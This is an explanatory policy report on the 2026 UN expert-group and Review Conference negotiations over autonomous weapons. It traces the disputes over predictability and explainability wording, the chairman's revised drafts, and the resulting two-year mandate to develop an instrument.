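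A ban could also exclude weapons that would spare civilians. Blanchard and colleagues call this an opportunity risk of overregulation. Russia made a similar claim at a meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations' machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said such weapons could significantly reduce harmful effects under the law of war, but gave no data. One reply is that showing that a weapon reduces civilian harm requires being able to predict its effects, at least on average. A ban on weapons whose average effects can't be predicted would therefore exclude few with established benefits.

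This reply is incomplete, because a weapon can perform well on average and still fail without a known pattern. Suppose artillery attacks on rocket launchers kill three civilians on average and attacks with a small munition kill one, but nobody can explain or predict which of the munition's attacks will go wrong. The ICRC's 2021 wording, which requires that users can both explain and predict a weapon's effects, might prohibit the munition and leave the artillery lawful. A rule that requires users to anticipate and limit the effects might allow the munition if its small charge and short flight limited the harm. The wording of a ban could decide whether it protects civilians in such a case.

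### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The convention's expert group spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years drafting "elements" for a possible agreement. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if users cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. It also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, and listed specific measures for human judgement and control. The draft did not ban weapons that target people, and it no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC still considered it a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

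Delegates argued over the wording during the group's final week of meetings. Machine transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) record Australia and Singapore asking for "adequately" or "sufficiently" before "predictable". The requirement could otherwise exclude every weapon, since none is perfectly predictable, but the added word lets each state decide what is adequate. Britain also wanted "sufficiently" and pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Ukraine, which is developing such weapons during a war, wanted to keep predictability and reliability, and called the paragraph "ordinary common sense" because any responsible user has an interest in both.

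On 3 September the group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft. According to a United Nations transcript, he had removed a paragraph on making and transferring weapons. Under an earlier version of that paragraph, in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except a few for training and developing countermeasures. In den Bosch explained that "shall" sounded like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

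He had also replaced a requirement to ensure understanding with one to ensure only that understanding is possible. A weapon with an accurate 500-page manual could meet the new requirement even if nobody in the crew had read the manual. The text still included predictability and reliability that afternoon, but Chile complained, according to another United Nations transcript, that explainability no longer had equal status with them.

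The group agreed on a text overnight on 4–5 September. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, describes the text as non-binding. It reports that the United States had sought flexibility, including on human judgement, and that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots thought states had substantially diluted the text "in the last hours". The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

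In den Bosch's summary of the adopted report lists a requirement for control and human judgement, with details of how people exercise them. It also lists measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The summary doesn't mention predictability or reliability, so it doesn't show whether the adopted report keeps the wording of 3 September.

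Whether the text covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do rather than its purpose. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch recorded that a weapon falls within the definition if it chooses targets from a category, but that a particular formation chosen by the attackers counts as a specific group. The American directive draws a similar line. In the same session, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. If other governments read the text the same way, it changes little about what they may build.

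### What the Review Conference decided

The convention's member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with this text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters, around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so one objection was enough to block the proposal.

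Early on 21 November the states settled on a two-year mandate instead. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the agreement a missed opportunity and again asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people.

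The new group can therefore return to the question of how predictable a weapon must be, but any member can again block its answer. In October, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. They could negotiate it outside the convention, as governments did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. That treaty has more than 160 members, but the United States and Russia never joined it.
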